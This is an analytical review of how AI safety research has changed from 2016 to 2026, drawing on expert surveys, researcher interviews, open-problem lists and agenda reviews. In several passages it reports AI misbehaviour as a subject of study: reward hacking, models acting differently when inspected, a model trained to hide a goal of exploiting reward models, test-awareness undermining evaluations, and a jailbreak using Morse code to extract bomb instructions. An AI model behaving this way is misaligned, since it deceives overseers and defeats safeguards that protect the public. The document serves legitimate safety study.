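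Even careful forecasters can mistakenly report a belief as a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked its expert panel what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it first published this figure as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after a reader objected.

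### Seventeen safety researchers

Interviews give less precise numbers than surveys but explain more of the reasons for people's views. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean of the research organisation FAR.AI interviewed 17 safety specialists, chosen partly for their variety and seniority. All of them already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

Seven of the 17 interviewees agreed, at least in part, that an AI system with the wrong goals would take control of the world, and two disagreed. The other eight can't be counted on either side, because McLean recorded only the views that came up in each conversation. One of the two who disagreed was Alex Turner, who had proved the theorems about power-seeking. He argued that language models usually understand what a short request means, unlike the over-literal machines in the early arguments, and that if an AI system did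 take over, it would be because a person had told it to.

Some researchers worried more about disasters other than an AI takeover. Nora Belrose estimated about a 1% chance of a takeover, but about a 5% chance that extreme inequality would become permanent once most people's work had no economic value. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that don't follow social and legal rules could destroy trust in banks, courts and other institutions, much as a rumour can start a bank run.

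When McLean asked which research would reduce existential risk the most, six people chose mechanistic interpretability, though two spoke against it. Four chose behavioural tests of models, and four chose governance research or technical work to support it. Agent foundations was not among these favoured subjects. Ajeya Cotra thought that behavioural tests could supply perhaps 85% of what was needed, and that interpretability had no clear definition of success and might not achieve its breakthroughs in time. The later disappointment with sparse autoencoders supports her doubts about interpretability.

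The question about the safety community's mistakes produced more criticism of theory than of anything else.

| Mistake | People who named it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract arguments for AI risk | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring about OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | 5 |
| Deferring to a few leading figures | 4 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |
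| Neglecting policy and public opinion | 3 |

The nine critics of abstract argument mainly had in mind Yudkowsky's early essays and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Four people also said that the field's research had been too theoretical, and two of them singled out MIRI's use of idealised agents. Jamie Bernardi blamed the neglect of policy on rationalists' distrust of governments. Holly Elmore suspected that technical people had wanted a technical solution because they enjoyed technical work.

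Evan Hubinger defended the older research, saying that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on when MIRI did much of its theoretical work. He now thought the best work was "all empirical". In his view, researchers turned to experiments because better models made them possible, so the change does not show that theory was a mistake at the time. His account fits the dates well, but it doesn't explain why MIRI paid so little attention to deep learning once others were experimenting with it.

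Much of the criticism was directed at MIRI, which had little chance to answer it because none of the MIRI staff McLean invited could take part. The critics also had the benefit of hindsight. McLean held the interviews between March 2023 and February 2024, when governments had suddenly become interested in AI safety. By then, policy work looked much more promising than it had ten years earlier.

### Practitioners on the changes of 2024

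Later in 2024, a few safety researchers who shared a workspace in the San Francisco Bay Area described what had changed in technical research since the previous September. They said more people were working on controlling models that might be misaligned, making models misbehave on purpose to study them, and protecting models from jailbreaks and theft. Dangerous-capability evaluations had become a major focus for companies and governments, and developers were talking much more about safety cases.

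Almost all of these changes happened within empirical work or between experiments and policy. The move away from theory was largely familiar to this group by then, although one person noticed new interest in proof-based methods. Neel Nanda said that sparse autoencoders had become a very big part of interpretability but had yet to beat simpler methods in a fair test. His own team's results supported this caution the following year. Another researcher had heard rumours of unpublished, failed experiments on scalable oversight. If the rumours were true, the published record makes that research look more successful than it was.

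### Why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why their estimates of existential risk differ so much. The experts fell into two broad groups, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. This disagreement resembles the old argument between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky over tool AI.

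Of the experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with this and similar ideas.

Field concludes that better explanations of the basic concepts would help. That would follow if people dismiss the danger because they are unfamiliar with the concepts, but they may be unfamiliar with them because they already find the subject implausible and have little reason to read about it. An experiment could separate these explanations by teaching the concepts to a random half of a group and then comparing the two halves' opinions. Knowing a term also doesn't necessarily give someone a good reason to worry. Several academic philosophers know the argument for instrumental convergence well and still doubt that it leads to catastrophe.

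Researchers' views may also depend on their access to advanced systems. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may know more about what the newest models can do, but they may also have joined because they expected rapid progress, or have absorbed that view from colleagues.

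Seventeen of the 25 expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep the models with the most advanced coding and research abilities for internal use. If they are right, more and more respondents to surveys of conference authors will never have used the systems they are asked about.

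## Lists of open problems from 2016 to 2025

Lists of open problems also show what researchers believe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presented five problems as suitable for experiments, 18 months after MIRI's agenda for mathematical theory came out. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the list for much larger models. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt worked on both papers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) covered only language models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) drew on comments from more than 100 people who met in Singapore in April 2025.

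| Year | Authors | Purpose | Categories | Kind of system assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Six researchers, four of them at Google Brain or OpenAI | Turn worries about accidents into problems ready for experiments | Wrong objectives (side effects, reward hacking); objectives too costly to check often (scalable oversight); faults in learning (unsafe exploration, unfamiliar situations) | A classifier or reinforcement learning agent, pictured as an office-cleaning robot |
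| 2021 | Four researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI | Update the 2016 list | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety | Large models trained on web data, which may later act as agents |
| 2024 | 42 researchers, mostly at universities | Give newcomers over 200 research questions, each about the size of a thesis | 18 challenges: seven in scientific understanding, six in development and deployment, five sociotechnical | Language models and agents built from them |
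| 2025 | A committee of eight, with comments from companies, universities and governments in 11 countries | Agree on priorities across borders | Risk assessment, development, control | General-purpose AI, including agents |

People who write such lists tend to pick problems that a machine-learning researcher could start on soon. Amodei and colleagues wanted ones "ready for experimentation today", and Anwar and colleagues prioritized ones that were not speculative. An unsolved problem may therefore be missing because nobody knew how to study it. For example, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists no 2025 agenda addressing the worry that a plan good enough to solve alignment might be too complex for people to check.

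In 2016, researchers still had to argue for experiments. Amodei and colleagues noted that earlier work on reward hacking was mostly theoretical, and thought that talk of superintelligence could lead to needless speculation. By 2021, the only reason Hendrycks and colleagues gave for focusing on empirical work was the practical one that they expected most of their readers to be machine-learning researchers.

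### Additions, omissions and new names

The 2016 list, by Amodei and colleagues, covers accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed systems. They supported research on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy but left it to others. Hendrycks and colleagues added malicious use, and suggested using machine learning to repair insecure software and to help political leaders forecast crises. The 2024 list, by Anwar and colleagues, also covers jobs, inequality, weak governance and the question of whose values a model should follow. They define safety to exclude intentional harm, yet include malicious use among their 18 challenges. In 2025, Song and colleagues left out policy research, so their list barely reflects the growth of governance work.

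One problem added in 2021 was new in substance. The developers of a large language model have to find out what it can do, whereas the designers of a cleaning robot already roughly know. GPT-3 models, for example, became able to do arithmetic as they grew, although nobody had set out to teach it to them. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that large research groups scan their models for hazardous abilities that nobody had yet seen, as dangerous-capability evaluations later did.

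Other problems were mostly renamed. Reward hacking was called "proxy gaming" in 2021 and "reward hacking" again in 2025. "Negative side effects", such as a robot knocking over a vase to take the quickest route, became "unintended consequences".

Safe exploration, the problem of learning by trial and error without doing damage, stopped being a separate heading. Amodei and colleagues had called it probably the most studied of their five problems. In their example, a cleaning robot needs to experiment with ways of mopping but must never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. A language model that learns from existing text can't make that kind of mistake. The problem came back once developers gave agents access to computers, because an agent that probes a network for new ways to finish a task can do harm. One remedy proposed in 2016 was to let an agent explore freely only where even its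 worst action would do limited damage. Developers now try to do this with a sandbox, an isolated computer system.

### Supervising the cleaning robot

These changes are easiest to follow in scalable oversight, because that problem has lasted from 2016 to the present. The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone for its owner. It could check well by asking everyone in the office whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask after every cleaning. Its designers really want to know how happy a person would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours.

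Suppose an inspection takes two hours and the robot needs 10,000 practice cleanings. Inspecting all of them would take 20,000 hours, about ten years of full-time work. Inspecting 1% would take 200 hours, or five weeks. The designers could use a quicker check for the rest, such as whether any dirt is visible, but then the robot might sweep dirt under the rug.

Amodei and colleagues suggested a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its reward for only a few attempts but is judged on all of them. A cleaning robot, for example, could use occasional detailed inspections to learn which easily observed signals to trust, and when. It might discover that a person's answer to "Is the room clean?" usually predicts the result of an inspection, and later that visible dirt predicts the answer. In a more interesting version, the robot chooses which cleanings people should inspect. A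 simple first experiment would give an agent its reward on a random 10% of attempts and test whether it learned almost as fast as with all of them. The learned reward model of 2017, which two of the same researchers helped to develop, put much of this idea into practice.

All of this assumes that a person who looks for long enough will reach the right verdict. The difficulty is the cost of looking.

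The 2021 list has no heading for oversight but covers the problem under the gaming of human approval and under honesty. Hendrycks and colleagues worried less that people would check a model too rarely than that the model might deceive them when they did. They compared this with Volkswagen's cars, which detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them. They suggested building systems to check claims that people could not verify in a reasonable time. Part of the problem was already in the 2016 list, whose example robot could hide a mess to earn its reward. More inspections would not solve the harder problem of a robot that recognises an inspection and behaves well only until it ends.

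In 2024, scalable oversight reappeared by name as one of the difficulties of evaluating language models, alongside mistakes by hired human raters and the biases of models that act as judges. By 2025, it had become part of the problem of controlling very powerful systems that might actively resist supervision. Song and colleagues mention one approach, nested oversight, in which less capable AI systems oversee more capable ones. A group at MIT had begun to estimate how reliable this would be.

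In the 2016 version of the cleaning robot example, the owner has too little time to inspect an office. In the 2025 version, the robot cleans a laboratory of contamination that the owner can't see, a second robot inspects the work, and the owner has to decide whether to believe the second robot. Both versions have the same gap between an easily obtained signal and the real goal. Paying for more human hours would have closed most of that gap in 2016, but it would not in 2025.

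### Accidents with ordinary causes

In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited", a 2020 workshop paper, Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe compared the vocabulary of the 2016 list with real accidents. They found that the vocabulary described some of what went wrong but left out much of the engineering and organisation around the AI system.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software kept changing its classification of the woman, who was crossing away from a crosswalk, which fits the problem of unfamiliar situations listed in 2016. But Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Research on objectives or exploration would not have fixed either of these two failures.

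The criticism is a little unfair to Amodei and colleagues, who were listing research problems, not causes of accidents. They also recommended careful engineering against reward hacking and mentioned real faults in systems that place advertisements. Still, a reader who took the five problems as a guide to how AI fails would not have anticipated much of what happened over the next few years.

Later lists partly answer Raji and Dobbe. Song and colleagues include "system safety", which covers human error, the failure of single components, and whether a worrying discovery reaches a company's senior managers. The next year's edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), goes further, saying that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. On this view, developers need both better methods and stronger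 incentives to use the ones they have.

### Research agendas and the shallow reviews

Researchers' methods have changed faster than the problems they work on. Gavin wrote in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023) that the field's active agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered it. He tried to index all of them because no common record showed which ones people had abandoned or renamed. He also thought that the big companies were relying almost entirely on scalable oversight, which would work only if models' abilities did not jump suddenly and the models did not learn wrong goals that nobody could undo.

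By 2023, Redwood Research had dropped an earlier project on training harmlessness into a model and was working on how to control models that may be misaligned. Gavin guessed that about ten people worked on control. The review's 2025 edition lists 22 publications on control from that year.

Theory about reinforcement learning agents had seemed less relevant after language models came to dominate the field, but at the end of 2024 the reviewers thought it mattered again, because developers were using far more reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. New entries in 2025 included emergent misalignment, with 17 publications, and "inoculation prompting", in which developers ask for mild misbehaviour during training so that the model does not learn to misbehave in general.

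The reviewers warned readers in 2024 not to mistake a long list of activity for progress. One person had even told them not to publish, because the length would mislead people. The 2025 figures support the warning. They include 44 publications on sparse coding, the family of methods that contains sparse autoencoders, compared with six on debate and four on weak-to-strong generalisation. Yet that same year, Google DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority because simpler tools had outperformed them.

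The reviews are useful as an index but not as a careful assessment. The reviewers spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025, and used only public information. A reader of the 2025 edition found that one entry gave invented titles for three real publications and cited a critique that did not exist.

### Four problems in 2026

Bengio and colleagues report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, so their staff may struggle to understand and check the oversight. This is a partial answer to the problem of supervising superhuman work, but nobody has shown that it is reliable. Experimental results are only moderately encouraging, since training a strong model on a weak one's labels worked worst for predicting human preferences. A supervisor may also share the faults of the system it supervises if developers built both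 from the same model, and Anwar and colleagues had already listed such correlated failures as an open problem. The 2026 priorities include ways to verify that AI supervisors are trustworthy, and guardrails made from AI systems that are not agents.

Researchers can find hidden goals in some models that they have deliberately trained to have them. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. This was a success, but the teams knew there was something to find, and the goal had left traces in the training data.

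Nobody has a comparable test for a goal that arose by accident. Song and colleagues wrote in 2025 that scientists largely did not know what coherent goals, if any, frontier models had, so alignment research in practice dealt only with behaviour. Behaviour has since become weaker evidence. Apollo Research concluded that its tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test.

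Robustness to attack has improved least relative to the stakes. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that defences were struggling to keep pace with attacks, and Song and colleagues described much the same situation in 2025. For example, outsiders discovered only after one model's release that it gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code. In 2021, a successful attack might have fooled an image classifier. By 2026, models outperformed experts with doctorates on some tests of biological and chemical knowledge that could help with weapons, and attackers could consistently get around the safeguards.

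Open models are even harder to protect. They are an estimated three to 12 months behind the best closed models in ability, and a few dozen steps of further training can remove many of their safeguards. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the hardest protection to undo. Because prevention has so many gaps, Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a fourth main area of research in 2026. This area includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing vulnerable software faster.

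It has also become harder to judge when the evidence is good enough to release a model. By 2026, several developers said their tests could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, so they could not base a safety case on a lack of dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues call AI auditing an immature field and ask evaluators to report the exact system they tested, how they tried to bring out its abilities, and what they assumed when inferring real risks from test results.

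Better reporting would make the evidence easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide how much is enough. Song and colleagues call this a dilemma because early precautions may prove unnecessary, while waiting for clear evidence may leave no time to act. Regulators of nuclear reactors and jet engines can set a tolerable failure rate and ask for evidence that a design meets it. Frontier AI has no agreed rate of this kind, and developing risk thresholds that companies and governments could share was still a research priority in 2026.
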